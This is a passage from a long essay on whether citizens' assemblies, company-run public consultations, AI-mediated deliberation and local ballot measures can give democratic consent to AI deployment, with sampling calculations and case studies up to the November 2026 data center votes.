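None of the five bodies was asked whether a particular AI system should be released. The Australian jury came closest. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care*, asked jurors under which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. That wording allowed them to answer "none". They welcomed AI under strong governance, and their answer means more because they could have refused. But they were judging a type of use rather than a specific product with a known error rate.

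The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* described the assembly's task as considering how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". Some members had hoped for a broader question. When members saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that suggests questions to emergency call operators, one asked why they were there at all. Another member, Hillary Moralez, said she had gone in hoping to "basically just stop everything" but had come to understand that this was not an option.

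Jessica Rhodes, an elementary-school behavioural specialist, complained that facilitators steered the group back to the set topic whenever anyone raised the environmental impact of data centers. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to include them as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, the programme that organised the assembly, defended keeping to the question on which the council wanted advice. That was reasonable given that the assembly had only about 40 hours, but it means nobody can cite the 35 recommendations as the county's permission to use AI, because the organisers had treated whether to use it as already settled.

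The members discussed when the county should stop using a system. One group proposed withdrawing any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred a limit of about 5%. An assembly could set such a limit before a system is introduced, and doing so would bring the assembly much closer to deciding on deployment. It would need better information than this assembly had. The county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members could not question the employees their rules would cover.

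Members of Ireland's parliament have called for a national citizens' assembly on AI, which would have an official standing that the health jury lacked. In 2017 an earlier Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and the next year the government held a referendum on the constitutional change this required. An assembly on AI would more likely lead to ordinary legislation than to a referendum. If it recommended banning some AI systems from Ireland, the government might be unable to comply, because EU law limits a member state's freedom to ban products that the AI Act allows.

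### When 40 people disagree with the country

Suppose that 55% of the public favours a measure, and that an assembly of 40 is a perfectly random sample whose members vote as they would have voted at home. The chance that exactly k of them are in favour is

C(40, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 40. Adding up the results for every k from 0 to 19 gives the chance of a majority against the measure, which is 21%, or about one in five. There is another 10% chance of a 20–20 tie. The assembly would have the same majority as the public only about two times in three.

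A larger random group is less likely to have a majority against the measure, but with 60 members, as in Belgium, the chance is still 18%. Tang recalls that in 2024 Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and brought together 447 people to consider fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. In a random group of that size, the chance falls below 2%. A large assembly can still deliberate in small groups. The Taiwanese participants talked at tables of ten and had to convince the rest of their table before an idea went further.

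Snohomish used another safeguard, requiring 80% support. If 55% of residents favour a measure, a random group of 29 would give it the necessary 24 votes only about once in 600 attempts, so a measure is unlikely to pass just because of who was drawn. But many popular measures would also fail. One that 80% of residents support would fall short slightly more than half the time, so the narrow defeat of the proposal on replacing staff is weak evidence of whether the county's residents would have supported it.

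Stratified selection prevents some unrepresentative results, such as an assembly with 32 men among its 40 members, but it does much less to ensure that members' opinions match the public's. Suppose that half the public are graduates, and that 80% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates favour the measure. Overall support is again 55%. Even if the organisers select exactly 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates, the opinions of those selected may not be typical of either group. The chance of a majority against the measure falls only from 21% to about 18%, even though education and opinion are strongly linked in this example.

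Stratification also cannot correct for traits that the organisers did not balance. Of the 7,000 Swiss people invited, 177 (2.5%) were willing and able to give up four days. The final group resembled the population fairly well in age and sex, but its members were unusually regular voters. The organisers had also asked everyone how they felt about AI but did not balance the group on those attitudes, which would have been easy. Doing so may matter more than balancing education, because the subject attracts both enthusiasts and people who want to stop AI entirely.

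None of these calculations allows for deliberation, which could give even a perfectly drawn assembly a majority that the public does not share.

### Deferring to the people in the room

Cristina Lafont thinks this last possibility makes it wrong to let a mini-public decide for everyone else. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she examines the claims that members mirror the public because organisers chose them by lot, and that learning and discussion filter out their ignorance and prejudice. Lafont argues that the more this process filters members' views, the less they mirror the public, because people who have spent several weekends on a subject no longer think like those who haven't.

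A Snohomish resident may disagree with one of the 35 recommendations. The council could tell her that people like her studied the matter and nearly all supported the recommendation, but she doesn't know whether she would have voted with them. Her disagreement may come from values the members don't share rather than from ignorance of the facts. The council would be asking her for what Lafont calls blind deference. She would have to obey a conclusion that she could neither help shape nor assess, reached by people she cannot vote out.

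Lafont would keep mini-publics and use them to challenge existing laws, alert the public to neglected problems and give unpopular arguments a hearing. Their conclusions would then have to persuade people in open debate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related case for paying less attention to specially convened assemblies and more to the enduring publics that shape how people act together.

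Landemore, whose *Open Democracy* also appeared in 2020, answers that citizens already defer to legislators, who hear evidence that most voters never see. If that is acceptable, deference to an assembly may be too, especially when everyone has an equal chance of serving on the next one. Landemore would also let the rest of the public follow the proceedings, propose subjects and demand a referendum on the results. These additions matter because they let the resident in Snohomish take part in the process instead of only obeying its results.

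The comparison with legislators is less convincing on accountability, since voters can remove a councillor who ignores them but not an assembly member. An equal chance of being invited also doesn't give everyone an equal chance of taking part. A care worker with no free weekends was as likely as anyone else to receive one of the Swiss letters, but much less likely to accept.

Fishkin concedes more, since he wants deliberative polls to be only advisory. In 2017 Mongolia passed a law requiring such a poll before parliament could amend the constitution, but parliament still made the decision. Lafont's objection largely doesn't apply to this arrangement, because nobody has to obey the sample. For the same reason, an advisory assembly could not authorise the release of an AI system.

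### Assemblies for the whole world

Landemore, Tang and the writer Andrew Sorota proposed a global assembly on AI before the current argument about slowing down. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), they cited older forms of public participation, such as New England town meetings and India's village assemblies. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas later suggested adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the board with it. An assembly with the board's powers could presumably have stopped a release. OpenAI has not adopted the idea.

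In September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had both called for pacing frontier AI development, Landemore and Tang proposed a different role for a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each can also leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only because he fears the others will leave first.

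Suppose each government values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down while its rival races at 0. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, which beats racing only if p is above 75%. A government that is 60% confident that its rival will slow down will race, but one that is 80% confident will slow down, even though their preferences are the same. Landemore and Tang therefore think the way out is assurance rather than coercion. They ask for verification and for a witness that all sides find credible. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are not enough, because the companies engage them and set the thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and governments and reflects humanity's diversity.

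The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing against a rival that has slowed down were worth 5, each government would do better by racing whatever the other did, and no witness could change that. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may well see the contest this way.

It is also unclear why either government would trust the assembly as a witness. An assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to world population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. American officials might not want it judging mostly American companies, and they might suspect that the Chinese members could not speak freely. The members also could not verify for themselves whether a company was secretly training a larger model. They would need inspectors whom rivals also trusted.

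The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should bear and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly, but badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had set beforehand. If this approach were applied to a slowdown, specialists would handle inspection and citizens would be asked what level of danger should trigger the slowdown.

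Landemore has a separate plan for writing a global constitution for AI when time may be short. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what, if anything, they want the technology to do and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months. People from around the world would then revise it in live online discussions with AI facilitators. If time allowed, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

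The plan would leave the world with something if AI developed quickly, and it could improve if AI developed slowly. Landemore acknowledges that the chatbot users in the opening consultation may not represent humanity, and that the companies would control the models that turned their answers into a text. An investigation by The Economist compared the values of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries, and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them instead of voiding them. That correction took more than a century in some countries, and a draft constitution that permitted an irreversible release would not leave time for a similar correction.

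Landemore compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite. The constitution could make a reckless release more embarrassing, but it could not give a company permission to deploy AI, and a company that ignored it would break no law.

The United Nations has a forum where citizens' views might be heard, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of such international talks. Connected by Data, the British group that serves as the campaign's interim secretariat, set out several possible designs in 2024. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes one in which local partners would hold discussions within a common framework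 and a global report would combine the findings.

Local assemblies would be cheaper than flying 100 people to one city, and they would let a village discuss the AI systems that affect it. But a report that combines many local discussions can hide disagreements between them, and the groups most eager to organise a meeting may not be typical. In September 2026 the campaign was still designing a toolkit for the assemblies. The Dialogue they hope to influence is a forum for governments to talk and has no power to approve or block an AI system.

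## Consultations run by AI companies

AI companies can stop a release, which the Global Dialogue in Geneva cannot do. Since 2023, several have also asked members of the public how their models should behave. Meta has done this through its Community Forums, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have run their own experiments.

### OpenAI's grants and its 1,000 reviewers

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. *Democratic inputs to AI* (OpenAI, 2023) listed sample questions, such as when a chatbot should offer emotional support, or whom an image model should draw when a user asks for "a CEO". Teams could write their own questions, but the programme covered only how models behave. OpenAI could change a model's behaviour as participants recommended and test the result, which is harder to do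 with a decision about jobs or the distribution of profits. OpenAI also steered teams away from yes-or-no questions, which would include whether to release a model.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But it did not intend the experiments to be binding, "at least for now", and said the answers mattered less than improving the process. It asked applicants to guard against "participation washing", or consulting people for the sake of appearances.

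Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's grants, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked ten. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. One team wrote guidelines that won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information. But in every session the team ran, a few participants thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

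In its account of the results, OpenAI mentions no product changes, though it announced a new "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

The new team's main experiment, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), did lead to a change. It compared the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, but did not review the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate their agreement with the Model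 Spec, because the AI had already learned from data on human preferences and might have favoured popular responses whatever the document said.

Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The review had a legitimate purpose, since a participant who ranks an erotic reply highly may not have thought about children using the same chatbot, and nobody can tell from one conversation whether a rule would allow political manipulation on a large scale. But the company decided which objections counted, and it did not check the final proposals with the people whose views they were supposed to express.

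### How Collective Constitutional AI worked

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on rules that the public had written. The company trains Claude partly through Constitutional AI, a method in which a written set of principles, called a constitution, guides the model's behaviour. Anthropic's employees had put together the constitution then in use. For the 2023 model, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

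For the consultation described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers admitted only people who had some familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced confused and off-topic answers. The filter also excluded people who knew nothing about the technology but would still have to live with it.

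Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives examples of the removed statements, including a proposal to restrict AI from people with a criminal record. The Collective Intelligence Project would presumably also have removed a statement that Anthropic should not release the chatbot at all, since no principle in a constitution could put it into effect.

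Software then placed participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who had voted alike close together, and divided the map into clusters. It found two groups, one almost twice as large as the other. For each statement s, the researchers multiplied the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

group-aware consensus(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300. If 95% of A and 30% of B agree with a statement, it has 75.5% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. A statement with 70% support in each group scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it.

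The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They matched the number in Anthropic's own constitution because they were more confident that training would work with a similar document. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses the objection, since the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. But it protects only the groups that the software detects. A rule that harmed 3% of each group and had everyone else's agreement would still score 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94.

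The method also drops the subjects on which people disagree most. The constitution left out both a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers left the model to resolve any conflicts between the principles that were included.

Staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a grader model compared pairs of responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle, and the chatbot learned from those choices. The researchers trained two small models the same way, except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's.

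About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Both models got about 72% on a test of general knowledge and 85% on school mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters found Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's announcement reported no significant difference.

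The public's model was two to three percentage points worse at matching Americans' political opinions, from the very liberal to the very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the model was probably doing what participants wanted, since they had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their politics. Nobody directly measured how well either model followed its constitution.

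The model remained a research project. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not address public input into companies' organisational or governance decisions, and warn against presenting it as wholly suitable for such decisions.

### Eighty thousand interviews and a new constitution

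In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The company chose the questions, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. Asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, 19% of respondents wanted help with routine tasks so that they could do better work, and 11% wanted more time for family and leisure. About 27% worried about unreliable answers, 22% about jobs and the economy, and 22% about losing autonomy.

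Interviewees could express mixed feelings, which a thumbs-up button cannot record. An Israeli lawyer who saves time by using AI to review contracts feared losing the ability to read them unaided. But all the interviewees were users who had volunteered, and the magic wand question presupposed that they wanted AI to do something.

Anthropic also commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans at about the same time, including people who did not use AI. Anthropic (2026) reports that 70% of non-users worried about job losses, compared with 54% of people who used AI at work every day. A consultation limited to users would have understated the worry. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. YouGov drew the sample from its online panel, and a large sample does not guarantee accuracy. Still,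 with trust this low, a company could hardly claim that the public is content to leave these decisions to it.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models while writing it, but mentions no public process. Landemore points out that tens of millions of people talk to the model and had no part in writing the constitution.

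The old constitution was a list of separate principles, which people can vote on one at a time. The new one explains the reasons behind Claude's values and sets priorities among them, so Polis votes would be a poor way to write it. But a citizens' assembly can discuss reasons and priorities, so the difference between the documents is a possible defence for using another public process, not for having none.

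### The Habermas Machine

Discussion is harder to scale up than voting because someone has to read what everyone says. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which its makers presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher, uses AI to help people who disagree find a statement they can all support. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the steps:

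1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines these predictions as if counting votes in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. Members rank the drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system then writes revised versions, which they also rank.

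Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI system that drafts statements of a group's shared views. British participants endorsed its statements more than those written by human mediators, and were less divided afterwards. The system's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but its revisions gave minorities extra weight after members had criticised the first draft.

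The groups had no more than five members. Tessler and colleagues worry that with thousands of people, the system might produce bland statements that offend nobody. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages so that participants can check each one.

The predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Any such inaccuracy did limited damage in the experiment because the real members saw the statement and could object to it. Larger versions that relied more on predicted votes would lose some of that protection.

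### Agents that argue for people

In 2026 DeepMind researchers reported a test of AI representatives that can take a person's place in the discussion. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, recruited 746 Americans through Prolific to divide imaginary budgets for AI safety. On the topic of privacy, for example, they had to split the money between consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Each participant tried three processes in random order:

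- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played invented people.
- With pluralistic agents, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then debated with the other agents on the participant's behalf.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant, took account of mock interviews with four invented people, and decided the budget without any debate.

An AI wrote the final budget in all three conditions. On a ten-point scale, participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues calculate that the pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and participating directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

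The 68% figure matches the most favourable of three satisfaction measures. On a questionnaire participants completed after each process, agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI, and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it (0.26 ÷ 0.38 = 68%). The same calculation gives 58% for the comparison participants made at the end, and 40% for the ratings they gave during each process. Agents still beat the single AI on every measure, and participants rated agents about as fair as direct discussion.

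A more important limitation is that participants held their direct discussions only with machines, so the experiment cannot establish that agents are nearly as good as a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans.

Sending an agent also gives a person less chance to learn. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after agents had debated for them. The difference is small but would probably matter more in a process lasting several weekends.

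The researchers ran 5,947 debates among agents representing invented people to find out what makes an agent influential. They measured influence by how closely the group's budget matched what each person wanted. If a person wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gave each priority 25, the differences add up to 40. The match is 100 minus half of that total, or 80.

Agents instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative had more influence. Speaking later and stating preferences as numbers also increased an agent's influence, although exaggerating those numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Among the underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Whether an agent relied on logical argument or personal stories made no significant difference.

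Human meetings also favour some speakers, and agents that take equal turns under false names remove some of the advantages of status. But if people had to supply their own agents, those who could afford the most persuasive model, or knew how to instruct it, could get more of what they wanted. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but have not tested this.

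They also suggest that agents could discuss information that companies cannot share with the public. An agent might then read a new model's secret safety tests and support the model's release on behalf of a person who will never see the tests. She could not judge whether the agent had represented her well and would know no more about the risks than before.

Many people seem reluctant to let AI act or decide for them. In a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, 26.6% were comfortable with an AI representing their arguments and only 9.5% with one attending a meeting in their place. When asked how they would like their community to make decisions, 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues so they can decide. The respondents were mostly under 35 and all had internet access, so older and less connected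 people might be even more reluctant.

### Predicting answers instead of asking

A pluralistic agent at least interviews the person it represents. It would cost even less to skip the interview and have a language model predict how a nurse in Ohio or a farmer in Kenya would answer.

DeepMind's researchers used invented people of this kind while developing their system and found them far too agreeable. In 1,000 early debates on how to govern large groups of AI agents, the representatives agreed so quickly that every debate ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to dividing budgets because that task forced the representatives to disagree. A company relying on the early debates might have concluded that the public would accept almost any policy.

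A language model should predict a real person's views better when it knows something about them. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed 90 Americans about their lives and their views on two policies: a $30 minimum hourly wage and priority for domestic applicants over foreign ones. A language model then read the transcripts and predicted each person's position on each policy. It was right only 82% of the time on average, even though the interviewer had asked about both policies.

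An error rate of 18% may do little harm if the mistakes cancel out, but they may not. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly split over an AI system, and a model wrongly counts 180 opponents as supporters. Its predictions are 82% accurate, but they put support at 68% instead of 50%. The company could discover the mistake only by asking some of the people, which is what it was trying to avoid. The predictions are also easy to manipulate, as Westwood showed with his invented respondents.

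Even if a future model could predict without error whether people would consent, its predictions would not count as their consent. Similarly, a surgeon cannot operate on a woman until she agrees, even if her brother knows for certain that she will. Perfect predictions would be excellent evidence of what people would say, but a company that could predict everyone's answer could usually ask them.

Shareholders already authorise other people to vote for them, and someone could similarly instruct an AI agent to accept a particular system if that system met certain conditions. If she understood what she was authorising and could cancel the instruction, the agent's acceptance might count as hers. The permission would come from her instruction, not from the agent's ability to predict her views, and it would cover only her.

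### How much power the public received

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for how much decision-making power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. It has six levels:

- **Level 0:** The organisation decides alone.
- **Level 1:** It seeks the public's recommendations when it chooses to, and interprets them as it likes.
- **Level 2:** The public process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand.
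- **Level 3:** The decision is binding.
- **Level 4:** A binding process starts automatically when a certain condition is met.
- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at Level 1. The other grades in this table apply their definitions.

| Exercise | Who set the question | What changed in a product | Level |
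|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs to AI | OpenAI, with some freedom for the teams | No change reported | 1 at most |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | One principle in Claude 3's constitution | 1 |
| Meta's Community Forums | Meta, working with Stanford | Rules on memory and notices to users, according to Meta | 1 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI | Some changes to the Model Spec | 1 |
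| Anthropic's user interviews | Anthropic | No change reported | 1 at most |
| Claude's 2026 constitution | No question put to the public | The document that guides Claude's training | 0 |
| Habermas Machine and pluralistic agents | Google DeepMind | None, as both were research | Not applicable |

Anthropic could have reached Level 2 without much difficulty. Before the vote, it could have published its rules for merging, rewording and rejecting statements, and promised to train Claude on the resulting statements. Companies have bound themselves before. Facebook once held user votes that could bind it if enough people took part, and Ovadya and colleagues put the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at Level 4.

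A higher level is not always better. The Oversight Board's members do not represent the public, and a badly informed group could bind a company to a dangerous decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether a process is representative, informed and hard to manipulate. They think the moral case for handing over power is strongest when a decision burdens outsiders who cannot easily opt out and its effects are large enough to justify the effort. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, but the exercises in the table dealt mainly with how models should behave or what people hoped and feared from them.

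### Who should do the asking

The best defence of company-run consultations is that nobody else could consult so many people so quickly. Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026 and that Meta AI has about as many. No government or international body has ever had two-way contact with so many people. Other public consultations can be very slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and campaigners helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys, a process that produced a fairer system but took 20 years.

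Ovadya and colleagues add that AI companies know their systems better than governments do, can act faster than legislators, and operate across borders. Some governments are also undemocratic, and people living under them may get no say unless a company asks them.

The objection is that a company seeking permission should not run the consultation that decides whether it gets it. A surgeon may hand a patient the consent form, but may not decide which of the patient's answers count. In Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers chose the participants, removed statements, set the cutoff for including statements and wrote the final principles. They had a sensible reason for each choice and disclosed far more than companies usually do. But similar choices could decide the result of a consultation on whether to release a model, when the company would have billions of dollars at stake. Consulting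 a company's users, even a billion of them, would also be a poor substitute for consulting the public, since the people most opposed to AI are among the least likely to have an account.

A company could help an independent body reach its users without controlling the consultation. OpenAI, for example, could show every ChatGPT user an invitation from the body, which would select the participants, recruit non-users by other means, write the question and publish the results. Ovadya and colleagues describe specialist organisations that already run such processes, much as outside suppliers provide voting systems for elections. The company would still have to commit in advance to acting on the result, because otherwise it could ignore an independent consultation as easily as one of its own.

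## Referendums, user votes and local consent to hazardous sites

The effect of a binding vote is known in advance. If a town's voters ban a kind of building, the town may no longer permit it, whatever the mayor thinks. Someone who votes to ban data centers is trying to change what developers may build and expects officials to understand her vote that way, whereas if she tells a pollster that she dislikes data centers, she is only giving an opinion. Her vote therefore comes much closer than her poll answer to meeting Raz's definition of consent, although Simmons doubts that most voters mean to consent to whatever the majority decides.

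### The data center votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks the measures down by type.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
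|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, usually on large data centers | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
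| Rezoning or other permission for data centers | 6 | Defeated |
| Extra review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters overall rejected data centers in ballot measures, more than half of which came from citizens rather than officials. Nine of the measures were non-binding, and the industry lost 31 of the other 32.

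The most common binding measure was a ban on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Eight Ohio towns added this ban to their charters, with support ranging from 60.7% in Oregon, near Toledo, to 82.45% in Granville, according to AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026). Grove City, Ohio, instead now requires voter approval for any development that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day, according to Bonatesta.

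These limits apply to a data center's use of land, power and water, regardless of what its computers do. A ban on data centers above 25 megawatts would allow a company to run a dangerous AI model in a 20-megawatt building but would block a 30-megawatt building used only to store photographs. Voters' concerns were also local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI development. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another and offer the same AI system to people in both. If enough towns refused, AI development might slow, but none of these voters decided whether a company may release a model.

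The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The measure would have required large industrial projects to have an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city approved them. The vote is also an unclear measure of support for data centers. The measure would not have affected the data center that the developer Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, said it was not a referendum on data centers, because it could have burdened other businesses too.

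Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, complained about a rewrite of the ballot summary that made the proposal sound more burdensome. He told the Minot Daily News (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026) that he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary. Wording can therefore affect a vote as well as a poll, and a town usually votes on only one version of the question.

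### Turnout, money and earlier polls

Turnout in Harwood was high. The 430 voters were about half the town's population, counting children. Putting local questions on the same ballot as a national election raises turnout, because people who came to choose a governor can answer them too. Some local votes at other times of year also attract many people. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes an April 2026 vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, as the first of its kind. About 4,000 people took part, and 66% chose to require voter approval for large tax-funded development districts.

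The AI industry lost every data center measure in Ohio, even though an affiliate of its political fund, Leading the Future, spent heavily in the state, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Spending on the measures themselves is hard to estimate. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, but that total includes races for governor and Congress. In Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people, the local chamber of commerce helped pay for mailers against the measure. Mailing every household in a town that size costs little.

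The results were close to what polls had suggested. Among people who took a side in the Annenberg survey from early 2026, 70% opposed new data centers in their area, compared with 77% of the voters in November. But the towns that voted were not typical, since many had organised opponents who collected signatures to put a measure on the ballot. A vote in every American town might have shown less opposition.

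The ballots also offered fewer choices than some polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, a ban on local data centers no longer had majority support when the alternative was to allow them with strong protections. Voters in the Ohio towns could choose only between a ban and the existing rules.

### What the votes changed

In Oregon, Ohio, the developer Vantage dropped its plan within days of the vote. The ban in Granville was largely symbolic because no one had proposed a data center there. The vote in Trenton, Ohio, blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project (Nissley 2026, *Trenton votes to ban data centers*), but its effect on another project is disputed.

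Trenton changed its zoning rules in 2025 to allow data centers, and that December it issued the developer Prologis a zoning certificate for a 250-megawatt project. Prologis says it has since spent more than $42 million (Giella 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). In November 2026 about 80% of voters approved a 25-megawatt limit. Nine days later Prologis sued the city in federal court, arguing that a new rule can't cancel a project that already has valid permits and is partly built. Residents have asked to join the case because they don't trust the city to defend the limit. Their lawyers argue that the city and the developer "actually share a common goal" (Nissley 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban*).

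If Prologis wins, Trenton voters will have control over the next data center but not over the one that led many of them to vote. An AI company that had already spent billions on a model could make a similar argument against a vote held just before the model's release. Voters would have more power if the vote came before the investment.

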